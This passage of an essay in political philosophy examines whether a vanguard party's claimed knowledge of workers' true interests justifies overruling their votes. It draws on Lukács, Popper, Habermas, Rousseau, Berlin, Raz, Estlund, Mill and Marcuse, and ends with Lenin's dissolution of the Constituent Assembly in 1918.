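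Lukács assumed that the proletariat had a single consciousness for the party to represent. He knew that a villager who had just entered a factory thought differently from someone who had worked there since childhood. But he held that workers' interests, which seem to diverge, "in fact coincide objectively", and that the rival labour parties represented stages in the growth of one class consciousness. On this view, a toolmaker and an apprentice disagree only because one has reached a later stage than the other. His main argument was that the *Communist Manifesto* makes sense only if the proletariat's economic existence is a unity. That argument will persuade only people who already accept the *Manifesto*.

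Lukács did not want the party to take the workers' place. He criticised the Blanquists for fighting on the class's behalf, and thought only the class itself could win its goals or keep them in the long run. He conceded that a communist party sometimes does act in the class's place during a revolution, but said it does so mainly to speed up the growth of class consciousness. He was equally critical of a party that follows whatever workers think at the moment, because such a party would have no standard for judging what they do. Feenberg (1988), in *The question of organization in the early Marxist work of Lukács*, reports that German and American critical theorists usually treat Lukács as an early Stalinist, while many French and Italian Marxists treat him as a romantic irrationalist. Feenberg credits Michael Löwy with showing that both views are wrong.

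The essay suggests that the party's survival is a test of its knowledge. Because the party constantly acts on its theory, Lukács wrote, "the consequences of a false theory would soon destroy it". A shop that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt because they can go elsewhere. But a party with a police force can misjudge the workers for decades and survive, as can a party so small that its mistakes hardly matter.

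### Whether critics can exempt themselves

If social position distorts people's thinking, it may distort the party's thinking too. The sociologist Karl Mannheim, who had belonged to the same Budapest discussion circle as Lukács, made this objection in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). *A New Concept of Ideology* (Horkheimer, 1930), a critical essay on the book, sets out Mannheim's argument. He thought Marxists had made an important discovery when they traced whole ways of thinking to class, but looked for class-bound thought only among their opponents. He wanted to apply the idea to every group, including Marxists.

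A Marxist can reply that the objection also applies to Mannheim. If social origins were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit his own theory along with everyone else's. Mannheim did not think they were enough. He held that each social position gives a partial view, and that intellectuals, who come from several classes and are not firmly attached to any of them, are best placed to combine these views. But this again gives one group a privileged position, and intellectuals have salaries and reputations to protect.

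The Marxist does better to borrow Rosen's point that a dubious motive for holding an idea does not disprove the idea, and then to produce evidence that people in other positions can check. This answers Mannheim well, but the party can then no longer ask workers to trust it because of its standpoint.

### When disagreement counts as a symptom

The party may instead explain away anyone who rejects its evidence. The philosopher Karl Popper encountered this habit in Vienna in 1919, when he was interested in Marxism and in the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. *An Examination of Sir Karl Popper's Political Philosophy* (1976) quotes his remark that "the world was full of verifications" of such theories. Popper noticed that when people saw no verification, Marxists said they were protecting their class interest and Freudians said they were repressing something.

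Popper contrasted this with Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount. Astronomers could measure this during the eclipse of May 1919, and a different result would have counted against the theory. Popper thought some of Marxism's early predictions were testable and had failed, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

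A party that would become more confident in its view whatever the workers said is reasoning badly, whether or not the view is correct. Suppose the party is 60 per cent confident that an illusion hides the benefits of a takeover from the workers. It plans to show them the accounts of worker-run plants and expects, with 80 per cent probability, that they will still say no. If a no would raise its confidence to 70 per cent, a yes must lower it to 20 per cent, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its current confidence (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60).

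In one Marxist reply to Popper, *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, Cornforth (1968) maintained that Marxism closes the mind only to dogmas and misrepresentations, and acknowledged controversy within Marxism. A more effective reply is that people do sometimes reject the truth because it threatens them, and that good scientists also defend theories against awkward evidence. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where this planet must be, and in 1846 found Neptune within a degree of that position. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found one.

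The astronomers' excuse for Newton was acceptable because they could check it separately, and the party can do the same with its excuses. If it says that the owner's newspaper misled the workers, it can find out whether similar workers who never read the paper voted differently. If they voted the same way, the party should stop blaming the newspaper.

### Rival claims to the same knowledge

Lukács's own career shows another difficulty. He had explained why the party represents the workers' consciousness, yet within five years the party judged him too far left and then too far right. According to Marxist Left Review, Grigory Zinoviev denounced him in 1924 at the Fifth Congress of the Communist International, the worldwide association of communist parties. Orthodox communists condemned his book as ultra-left. In 1928 he proposed a democratic dictatorship of workers and peasants for Hungary,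 and the party condemned this as a right-wing deviation. The Soviet party expelled Zinoviev himself in 1927, and Stalin's government had him shot in 1936.

Whole parties quarrelled in the same way in the early 1960s, when the Soviet and Chinese parties, which both claimed to apply the science of Marx and Lenin, accused each other of betraying it. The dispute over Lukács continues. Turley (2013), in *The antinomies of Georg Lukács*, argues that Lukács's work is an obstacle to revolutionary politics, although leading members of Britain's Socialist Workers Party have called themselves his disciples.

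If five parties each claim to know the workers' interests and make five incompatible proposals for the plant, at least four of them are wrong. A worker who cannot tell which party is more likely to be right should give each at most a 20 per cent chance. The parties' sincerity does not help the worker choose between them, and neither does each party's ability to explain the other four as products of a less developed consciousness, since all five can do that.

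The best reply is that experts often disagree even though one of them is right. In the 1850s most English doctors blamed cholera on foul air, while John Snow blamed contaminated water. Two companies supplied water to the same London streets, and one of them drew it from a dirty stretch of the Thames. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 37 among the other's. This was good evidence for Snow's view, and anyone could repeat the count. A vanguard party can likewise be right when its rivals disagree. But to show that it is right, it needs a comparison that those rivals would have to take seriously, which it cannot get by expelling or shooting them.

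The party might also point out that all five agree workers would be better off without the owner. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, but weak evidence if all five learned it from the same books.

### Agreement under good conditions

Some philosophers have proposed that the people a theory describes should confirm it themselves. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas compared the critic of ideology to a psychoanalyst. An analyst may suggest that a patient resents his brother, but for Habermas the suggestion is confirmed only if the patient comes to recognise himself in it. Geuss, whose three grounds for criticising beliefs come from the same tradition, applied this to theories of society. Such a theory must fit the facts, like any other, but the people it describes must also be able to accept it freely after reflecting on their own situation.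 If the party claims that the apprentice defers to owners because of his upbringing, it must put this claim to him, and he must be free to reject it.

This gives the workers more authority than Lukács did. Habermas did not accept that a party could decide for them what was true, because he thought people can enlighten each other only if everyone takes part. But a single refusal cannot refute the theory. A worker may say no because his foreman is listening, or because he has had only five minutes to think. Geuss and Habermas therefore ask what people would accept if nobody threatened them, everyone were free to speak and ask questions, and they had the relevant information.

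The party can abuse this requirement by changing the conditions whenever it loses. After the first refusal it asks for a ballot without foremen in the room, which is reasonable. After the second it wants the owner's newspaper closed. After the third it says that nobody who grew up under capitalism can choose freely, and that the workers need several years of political education before their answer counts. "Good conditions" then means little more than conditions under which the workers agree with the party. If the party never creates these conditions and only says what the workers would accept under them, it is again imputing an answer. If it seizes the plant before asking, the workers' approval may result from the takeover.

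The party can guard against this by describing the conditions before anyone answers, without mentioning the answer it hopes for, and by letting an opponent help set them. It must also say in advance that a refusal under those conditions would count against it. Even then, the workers might agree because the organiser is persuasive, just as patients may accept whatever their analyst suggests, so they should also hear from someone equally persuasive on the other side.

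### Asking people after they have deliberated

Fishkin's deliberative polls come close to meeting these requirements. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest changes of opinion in one of them, America in One Room. In September 2019 the organisers brought a stratified random sample of 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. A politically mixed advisory committee vetted the briefing papers. Participants questioned experts from opposing sides and discussed the issues in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions. They never voted as a group. Before and after the weekend they privately rated 47 policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions but did not take part in the discussions.

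The study concentrates on 26 proposals that sharply divided the two main parties. Some of the changes were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
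| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The average positions of Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. Researchers could measure what these voters thought under better conditions instead of guessing, and the answers did not all favour one side.

The study shows that the weekend changed people's opinions, but not why. In earlier polls that tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the discussion seems to matter. But each party's members also rated the other party 13 or 14 points higher on a 100-point scale afterwards, and some may have changed their minds because they had come to like people who disagreed with them. The sample consisted of registered voters, so it contained no undocumented immigrants, and on that subject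 the participants were mostly judging other people's interests. Fishkin, who co-wrote the study, also invented the method, which a writer for Democracy Journal calls "more or less owned and operated" by him.

Most of the changes in opinion did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned both groups again in July 2020 and report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that the participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and that the remaining effect "appear[s] to wash out" in comparison with the control group. Their voting intentions still differed, however. Shortly before the election of November 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the reversal does not matter for consulting the public, because they want to know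 what people think while the arguments are fresh. But someone who wants to know the participants' true interests has to choose between their opinions in Dallas and their opinions at home ten months later, and can't use the survey to decide.

The factory could hold such a poll by drawing 100 of its 1,000 workers by lot, paying them for three days, and having the party and the owner each write half of the briefing. If 70 of the 100 then privately preferred a takeover, the party would have good evidence that roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the whole workforce would prefer it after the same three days. The party would still have to persuade the other 900, who would not have changed their minds.

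### Groups that made their own diagnosis

Participants chose their own questions in the consciousness-raising groups that American feminists began to form in the late 1960s, whereas the organisers choose them in a deliberative poll. Carol Hanisch, a member of an early group in New York, described the method in *The Personal Is Political* (1970). The women took turns answering a question from their own experience, such as what happened in a relationship when the man earned less, and then looked for what their answers had in common. Many found that other women shared problems they had thought were private.

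In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. The authorities refused her unemployment benefit because she could not name an acceptable reason for leaving. When she told a group of women what had happened, they discovered that all of them had had similar experiences. They had no word for it, so they settled on "sexual harassment". The women had lacked an idea they needed to understand their own situation, much as theorists of ideology claim workers do, but they worked it out together without a vanguard.

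Some of these women rejected the diagnosis of false consciousness. Redstockings, another New York group, declared in its 1969 manifesto that women submitted to men because of constant daily pressure, not brainwashing. An outsider who saw a wife defer to her husband might have concluded that she believed in his authority, but the women in the group could say what would happen if she stopped deferring.

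Their method also had weaknesses. The political scientist Jo Freeman, who took part in the movement, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that groups without formal leaders often fell under the control of a circle of friends whom nobody had elected or could remove. Members had chosen to join, so they could not speak for women who stayed away. In 1972 Phyllis Schlafly began a campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of equal legal rights for the sexes. The campaign attracted thousands of women, many of them housewives, who thought the amendment would deprive them of legal protections. They too were speaking from experience, so a feminist group could not settle its disagreement with them by saying that women know their own lives best.

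## Whether knowing better gives a right to overrule

Suppose a takeover would be better for most of the 1,000 workers and the party knows this, but the workers still vote 700 to 300 for the 4 per cent. To justify seizing the plant anyway, the party still needs step four, a reason why its knowledge gives it authority over people who have rejected its advice.

### Rousseau's general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked how people could live under laws and still be free. He answered that they should obey only laws they had made together. He called the will that citizens have for their common good the *general will*, and distinguished it from the *will of all*, the sum of what each person wants for himself. For example, every household in a town may want to pay no tax, while its members, as citizens, also want a clean public well. Rousseau thought that the general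 will always aimed at the common good, but that the people could be deceived about what would achieve it.

Rousseau thought a new people would lack the judgement to design good laws, so he introduced a *legislator* of superior intelligence to draft them. The legislator resembles a vanguard in knowing better than the people, but he has no power to enact laws or use force, and so cannot overrule them. Only a free vote of the people can show that a proposal matches the general will. Rousseau did let the legislator deceive the people by claiming that the laws came from a god, since those who could not follow his reasons might still trust a divine source.

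Rousseau's notorious phrase "forced to be free" refers to a citizen who refuses to obey the general will and is compelled to do so by the whole body of citizens. The surrounding sentences describe someone who wants a citizen's rights without the duties. Suppose the factory workers vote to pay $5 a week each into a strike fund, and one man who took part in the ballot stops paying but still expects to draw on the fund. The others make him pay. Rousseau's reason for compulsion is that common laws protect each person from depending on anyone else's favour, and people who exempt themselves weaken that protection. On this reading, the workers are enforcing a rule the man helped make, and nobody claims to know his hidden wishes.

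The party cannot use Rousseau's argument, because it is not the whole body of workers and the workers voted against it. Rousseau also denied that a people could hand over its lawmaking to representatives, so the party could not claim to make laws for the workers even if they had voted for it.

Other passages help the party more. Rousseau wrote that when private interests take over an assembly, the general will goes unexpressed but remains unchanged. A leader can then say that a vote he lost recorded only private interests. Lenin made a similar argument when his government dissolved an elected assembly in January 1918, saying that its votes no longer reflected what the people wanted. The modest reading of "forced to be free" fits its context better than the sinister one. But Rousseau gave citizens no reliable way to tell whether a vote had expressed the general will, and a leader who claims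 to have one can use the theory against the assembly it was meant to protect.

### How coercion comes to look like freedom

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture first given at Oxford in 1958, Berlin (1969) described how people could start from a love of freedom and end by defending tyranny. He distinguished *negative* liberty, which depends on how far others leave a person alone, from *positive* liberty, which depends on who or what governs that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to someone, and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons.

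The sequence begins with the wish to be one's own master, which is harmless enough. But people can feel enslaved by their own impulses as well as by other people. A gambler who vows on Sunday to stop betting and bets again on Monday may see himself as divided between a self that plans and a self that gives in, and may call the planning self his "real" one. Next, someone identifies the real self with a larger whole, such as a church, a nation or a class. Its leaders can then describe disciplining its members as self-control. Finally, the leaders can say that members who resist them are becoming freer, because those members' real selves are getting what they want.

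The apprentice might go through the early stages himself if he came to feel that his habit of deferring to owners was not really his own. The party adds the later stages by telling him that his real self is the working class, which wills the takeover, and that the guards who keep him away from the wage agreement are carrying out his own decision.

Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that they had already chosen the goal and so were not being coerced, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* illustrates the difference with fluoride in drinking water. An official who adds it against the residents' wishes, saying that it will save their teeth, admits that he is overruling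 them. They can reply that the benefit is too small to justify this, or that toothpaste would work as well. If he says instead that their real selves have asked for fluoride, he denies that he is overruling them and so sees no need to justify it.

This distinction also limits what a full-information account of interests can justify. Suppose a woman would have bought a field if she had known there was oil under it. She still has not bought it, so nobody may take the price from her bank account. Likewise, even if a fully informed toolmaker would want the takeover, the actual toolmaker has not agreed to it.

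Berlin thought the mistake was easier to make for anyone who assumed, as many philosophers did, that every genuine question has one true answer and that true answers cannot conflict. A ruler who believes this needs to consult only his own reason, and if his subjects disagree with a rational law, he can conclude that they are irrational. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher of the early nineteenth century, held that the insight people would later gain justified compelling them. But Berlin doubted that all rational aims are compatible. If he was right, the toolmaker who prefers her pension to a vote on production need not be making a mistake that education could correct.

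Berlin's historical claim is more disputable than his distinction. Dimova-Cookson, in *Defending Isaiah Berlin's Distinctions between Negative and Positive Freedoms*, notes that many readers find his link between positive freedom and totalitarian governments tenuous. She thinks it fairer to associate positive freedom with the pursuit of social justice. In an interview quoted by the Open University, Berlin himself called positive liberty "essential to a decent existence", and said that unlimited liberty for factory owners had allowed them to employ children in coal mines. He still believed that perversions of positive liberty had done more damage, and gave the example of a "Party Central Committee" that claims to know people better than they know themselves. Someone can doubt that the idea caused the damage and still accept that a person forced to do something is not doing it freely.

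A party can also avoid Berlin's objection by admitting that it coerces the workers and saying that it does so for their good. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin allowed that people need other goods besides freedom, such as security and peace, and must sometimes receive them whether they want them or not. He added only that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". His argument therefore rules out the party's claim that it leaves the workers free, but doesn't settle whether the party may coerce them.

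### Being wrong about one's own purposes

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought some liberals had become too frightened of positive freedom. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979), he complained that critics of positive freedom usually attack an extreme version, such as the theory behind official communism. He compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. London had far more traffic lights, so someone who only counted the actions that rules prevent might conclude that Albanians were freer. Hardly anyone would accept this, because worship matters more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. Taylor concluded that we cannot judge how free people are without judging which of their purposes matter.

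Taylor then argued that people can be wrong about their purposes. Askland explains in *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom* that the argument depends on our having desires about our desires. A man whose fear of public speaking keeps him out of a career he wants may see the fear as an obstacle and think he could lose it without losing any part of himself. Other people may have such fears without noticing them. Taylor asked how anyone could be incapable of error about what he wants, "unless there is nothing to be right or wrong about".

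Taylor is right about this, and his argument fits the apprentice well, but it does not justify the party in ruling him. A close friend may notice that the apprentice is afraid of responsibility. Taylor denied, however, that any official body could possess a doctrine or technique for putting people right, because people differ in what fulfils them. If the party attributes one purpose to all 1,000 workers, it is relying on such a doctrine.

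Askland thinks Taylor still makes political freedom depend too much on psychology. We normally judge a right to vote by whether officials count the ballots honestly and voters have worthwhile candidates. If we also had to ask whether each voter understood himself, nobody's right would be secure, since someone could always suspect a hidden fear. Askland would keep political freedom separate from personal freedom and make exceptions only for people with severe disturbances. This seems the better rule for institutions, even if Taylor is right about individuals. The apprentice's deference is a reason to talk to him and take him to see a worker-run plant, but not to discard his ballot.

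### The case for a right to overrule

A party that admits it is using coercion can find its best argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz argued that authority is normally legitimate when people will comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons for themselves. He called this the *service conception* of authority, because it holds that authority exists to help the people under it. It does not normally require their consent.

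The view explains many cases well. The safety inspector who has measured the dust in the workshop may order everyone to leave the grinding room after four hours, even if the workers did not elect her. They already have a reason to avoid lung disease, and they will avoid it more reliably by obeying her than by each judging how the air smells. Raz also thought that people should let a legitimate directive replace their own judgement, since workers who obeyed the inspector only when they already agreed with her would lose the benefit of her readings.

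Raz's test favours the party's takeover in one respect. Suppose that in decisions with a single right answer, the party is right 80 per cent of the time and a typical worker 60 per cent. A worker would then be right more often by following the party than by deciding alone. His disagreement with the party doesn't matter, because the test concerns the reasons he has, whether or not he recognises them.

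But the workers do not decide alone. If each of 1,000 voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is almost certain to be right. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785. The party would then do worse than the ballot it wants to overrule. If an illusion reduces each worker's chance to 45 per cent, however, the same calculation gives the majority less than one chance in a thousand. The case for the party therefore depends on showing that the workers are worse than a coin flip on this particular question, and it is not enough that the party knows more than any one of them. (Workers who read the same newspaper will not make independent mistakes, so neither figure would be exact.)

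Raz's test also applies to each person separately. In his example, an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about drug safety, although other people do. Similarly, the party might have authority over the apprentice but not over the toolmaker, who understands her pension better than it does. Yet it cannot seize the plant for only one of them. The party could argue that the workers need a single decision, as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but a binding ballot would also give them one.

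Raz added a condition that is a more serious problem for the party. In some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Most of us would not want a committee to choose whom we marry, even if its couples stayed together longer. The party says that a takeover is good for the workers largely because it would give them control over their work. If it is valuable for workers to decide such things themselves, the party destroys some of that value when it cancels their decision about who should run the plant.

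In a 2006 article Raz argued that people must also be able to find out that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise it cannot help them act better. The inspector can show the workers her readings and record. The party can show them the results of worker-run plants, but according to its theory they are in no state to judge. If they could tell from these results that the party was a good guide, they would probably have voted with it.

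### Being right and being the boss

Estlund, who objected to giving educated people extra votes, also denies that knowing better is by itself enough to give someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he grants that political questions can have right answers, and that some people know these better than others. He calls the inference that those people may therefore rule the expert/boss fallacy, and says the proper reply to someone who makes it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

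Estlund thinks nobody may coerce others using a justification that someone with a *qualified* point of view could reject. A point of view is qualified if it is reasonable enough for its objections to count, even if it is mistaken. A passenger on a sinking ferry should obey the officer who knows where the lifeboats are, and no reasonable person would object to that. At the factory, reasonable people disagree about whether the party is the expert. The toolmaker can doubt that it has weighed her pension properly, and the rival party can doubt that worker ownership is safer than state ownership. Even if the party is right on both points, Estlund would deny it authority. His requirement also makes it hard to justify governing by simulated informed opinion, since reasonable people can disagree about the test and the equation.

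Majority rule also forces people to live with decisions they reject, as it did the 300 workers who lost the factory vote. Estlund answers that a ballot does not require any worker to accept that some of his workmates have better judgement than he does. He also thinks that democratic decisions must be better than random ones, because otherwise we might as well toss a coin. A defender of the party can use this requirement against him if ideology makes the majority's decisions worse than random.

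A more troublesome objection concerns who is qualified. Estlund excludes some points of view, so the party could say that workers under an illusion are not qualified to reject its authority. Its rivals could disqualify its supporters in the same way. The requirement is useless unless the grounds for excluding someone don't depend on an answer to the question in dispute. The toolmaker would easily pass such a test, though a man who cannot follow what a ballot is about might fail it.

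Raz and Estlund differ most over whether benefiting someone can be enough to create authority over her. Raz's view is more convincing in emergencies, and in technical matters where people already agree on the aim. In the dispute over the plant, both the aim and the party's expertise are disputed, so even Raz's conditions give the party little support.

The party might then ask for less, and promise to veto the workers' votes only when they make a grave mistake. In the London Review of Books, the historian Quentin Skinner describes an older idea of liberty that counts against this offer. Roman writers thought a slave with a kind master was still a slave, because he lived at someone else's mercy. English parliamentarians used the idea in 1642, when Charles I claimed a right to veto their legislation on the militia. Henry Parker argued that if the king was sole judge of such matters, the people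 held their lives and liberties "at mere discretion". Workers whose votes count only when the party approves are in the same position, even if it never uses the veto. The party can fairly reply that the workers already depend on the owner's goodwill. But that is an argument for giving them power over the plant, and under the veto they would depend on the party's goodwill instead.

### Mill's exception

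The remaining defence is that the party needs to overrule people only until they can judge for themselves. John Stuart Mill, the best-known liberal opponent of coercing people for their own good, accepted a version of this. In *On Liberty* (1859), he exempted children and societies he considered backward from his principle. He wrote that despotism was legitimate in such societies if it aimed to improve the people and did so, and that liberty applied only once people could improve through "free and equal discussion".

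Mill thought that every nation his book dealt with had reached that point long before, so he would have had no grounds for applying the exception to English factory workers, who could read a pamphlet and argue about it. He had places such as India in mind for the exception. From 1823 until 1858 he worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

In 1823 the company's government in Calcutta began to require newspapers to obtain licences. The reformer Rammohan Roy closed his Persian-language paper in protest, and he and other Indians petitioned against the rule. A later governor-general lifted the restrictions in 1835. The petitioners were plainly capable of discussion, and the government had restricted it. A ruler who justifies his power by saying that his subjects cannot discuss politics has a reason not to notice when they do, and the power to make discussion harder.

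The comparison with children fails here. A parent's authority ends at an age fixed by law, even if the parent is sure that the child is still too immature to manage money. Mill set no date for the end of colonial despotism and named no independent judge. The officials who decided whether India was ready would lose their posts if it was. Mill saw some of the danger. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he warned that one people could not really govern another, though it might keep it as a preserve for its own use. He still hoped that a body of expert administrators could do better.

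After the First World War, the League of Nations tried adding outside supervision. It assigned former German and Ottoman territories to Britain, France and other states as mandates, some of them on the ground that the inhabitants were "not yet able to stand by themselves". A commission in Geneva examined the governing states' yearly reports but could not order those states to leave. Iraq was the only mandate to gain independence before the Second World War, in 1932. In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The vote was 89 to none, with Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal among the nine abstentions.

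Even a tutor who decides well may do harm. Berlin observed that a citizen of a newly independent Asian or African state sometimes complained less about rude treatment by his own people than he had about a just and well-meaning administrator from abroad. He thought such people wanted others to recognise them as having a will of their own, which good administration could not provide. Berlin distinguished this desire from the desire for liberty, and he knew that dictators could exploit it. But anyone weighing the benefits of tutelage should also count the insult as a harm.

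Mill's example of the unsafe bridge shows how brief a justified override can be. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that will collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows of the danger, Mill thought, he should normally decide for himself whether to take the risk. At the factory, the same reasoning might justify delaying the signature for a week if the workers had not seen the accounts, but it would not justify ignoring a second vote after they had read them.

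### Marcuse and intolerance towards the right

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse doubted that people in rich democracies were yet able to use free discussion. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that advertising, work and mass entertainment gave them false needs, which made them want things that kept them obedient. In his view, individuals must finally decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to give their own answer. He wrote that from Plato to Rousseau, the only honest answer to how such people could become free had been an educational dictatorship by those who knew the real good. He asked who would educate the educators, and he called the answer obsolete because knowledge of how to give everyone a decent life no longer belonged to a small elite.

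In his 1965 essay "Repressive Tolerance", Herbert Marcuse stopped short of proposing dictatorship, but he wanted to withdraw freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promoted aggression, armament or racial discrimination, or that opposed extending social security and medical care. He said tolerance should favour movements of the left over those of the right. He argued that existing tolerance was not neutral, because when a few owners control the newspapers and broadcasters, giving every opinion the same legal freedom leaves the established ones with an enormous advantage.

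This is a serious complaint about unequal means of persuasion, and the factory party could make it about the owner's newspaper. Silencing the owner's supporters would not fix this, because the toolmaker would then hear only the case for a takeover, and the party would learn very little from her vote about what she thought after considering both sides. The workers could instead give the party its own newspaper, or equal time at meetings, and still hear the owner's case.

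Marcuse knew that someone would have to decide which movements were regressive. He used Mill's phrase to say that anyone "in the maturity of his faculties" was qualified, meaning anyone who had learned to think rationally and independently. He conceded that no existing government would carry out his proposal. In a 1968 postscript, he denied that he wanted rule by an elite, however intelligent. He wanted a struggle for real democracy instead.

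But Marcuse provided no procedure for identifying the people who had learned to think independently, or for ending the restrictions once enough others had joined them. If a government adopted his policy and a majority later wanted to let the banned parties compete again, its officials could conclude that the majority had matured and no longer needed protection, or just as easily that it was still under those parties' influence. Marcuse gave the majority no means of overruling the officials.

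## Russia from the Constituent Assembly to the Tenth Party Congress

In 1902 Lenin had not settled what the party should do if it lost a vote. He had to decide in November 1917, when the party lost a national election less than three weeks after seizing power.

### The election and the closing of the Assembly

Strikes and mutinies in Petrograd brought down the Tsar in February 1917. (Dates up to January 1918 follow the Russian calendar of the time, which ran 13 days behind the western one.) A Provisional Government promised that an elected Constituent Assembly would write a constitution and decide who owned the land. Meanwhile, workers, soldiers and peasants elected councils called *soviets*. The Bolsheviks wanted the soviets to take power, but they also demanded the Assembly and attacked the government for delaying it. According to Cliff's *Revolution Besieged*, Lenin had repeatedly called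 the demand for the Assembly one of the three pillars of Bolshevism.

On 25 October the Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government, and a national congress of soviets put them in power. As Trotsky recalled in *Lenin*, Lenin almost immediately wanted to postpone the Constituent Assembly election, lower the voting age to 18, redraw the candidate lists and outlaw the Cadets, the main liberal party. His colleagues replied that they had blamed the last government for this kind of delay, and Lenin gave way.

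Voting began on 12 November. The Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs), who had mass support among the peasants, came first. Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly* gives the various SR factions about half of 42 million votes, the Bolsheviks 24 per cent and the Cadets 5 per cent. Serge's *Year One of the Russian Revolution* (1930) gives the SRs 58 per cent and the Bolsheviks 25 per cent of 36 million votes. Serge's figures come from an early count by an SR, N. V. Svyatitsky, who lacked the returns from many districts. Historians also disagree about who counts as an SR, because the Ukrainian SRs and other national parties were allied with the Russian party and sometimes shared its lists. Without these allies, the SRs had about 40 per cent. On any of these counts, about three-quarters of voters did not vote for the Bolsheviks.

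The Bolsheviks did much better among the people they claimed to lead. In Petrograd and Moscow they won 837,000 of 1,765,000 votes, or 47 per cent, against 218,000 for the SRs. In the army and navy they almost equalled the SRs, with 1.79 million votes to 1.89 million, and on the two fronts nearest the capitals they won by a million to 420,000.

The Assembly met on 5 January 1918. That day Bolshevik forces fired on a march in its support and killed several people. Serge, who joined the Bolsheviks in 1919 and plainly despised the SRs, describes the session. Yakov Sverdlov, a leading Bolshevik, asked the deputies to endorse a declaration by Lenin that approved the new government's measures and limited the Assembly to working out general principles. The majority refused, and elected the SR leader Viktor Chernov as president by 244 votes to 153. The Bolsheviks walked out, followed later by the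 Left SRs, who had supported the October rising. At about four in the morning a sailor told Chernov that the guard was tired and asked everyone to leave. The deputies rushed through a land law while men in the hall cocked their rifles. Red Guards kept the deputies out the next day, and the soviets' central executive committee dissolved the Assembly that night.

### Lenin's reasons

Lenin (1917) had set out his case three weeks earlier in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*. Its nineteen numbered points contain three quite different arguments against accepting the result.

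Thesis 5 concerns the candidate lists. The SRs had submitted joint lists in mid-October, before the rising, and split after the vote. A peasant who favoured the Left SRs could usually vote only for the joint list, and Trotsky claimed that the party's right wing held three-quarters of the places on it. Lenin's complaint was reasonable and did not depend on a theory of ideology. Separate lists could have changed the outcome. Nobody knows how many SR voters preferred the left wing, but if the Bolsheviks had 24 per cent of the vote and all the SRs together 50 per cent, the Bolsheviks and Left SRs would have had a majority if more than 52 per cent of SR voters preferred the left.

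In theses 6 and 15 Lenin argued that most voters "could not yet know the full scope and significance" of a revolution that was less than three weeks old. They had not seen the new government publish the Tsar's secret treaties or sign an armistice, so he argued that the Assembly could not represent what they really wanted about peace. This resembles the full-information accounts of people's interests. But voters never know the results of a policy in advance, so the argument would discredit almost any election. The Bolsheviks did not know the results either, and better information later turned some people against the government. When it signed a peace treaty with Germany at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918, giving up huge territories, even workers at the state arms factory in Tula reportedly thought the treaty treasonous.

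In Thesis 16, Lenin wrote that the interests of the revolution "stand higher than the formal rights of the Constituent Assembly". If this is true, even an election with up-to-date lists and well-informed voters would have had no more authority over the government. Plekhanov had said much the same in 1903. Of the three arguments, only the one in Thesis 16 would justify overriding the voters outright, while the other two are reasons to hold a new election.

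In thesis 18, Lenin called for new elections as the only painless way out of the crisis. But he also required the Assembly to recognise Soviet power "unreservedly", along with its policy on peace, land and workers' control, which were the main questions voters might have wanted to decide. In thesis 19, he promised "revolutionary" measures if the Assembly refused. A new election on these terms could have changed the deputies but not the government, and the Bolsheviks never held one.

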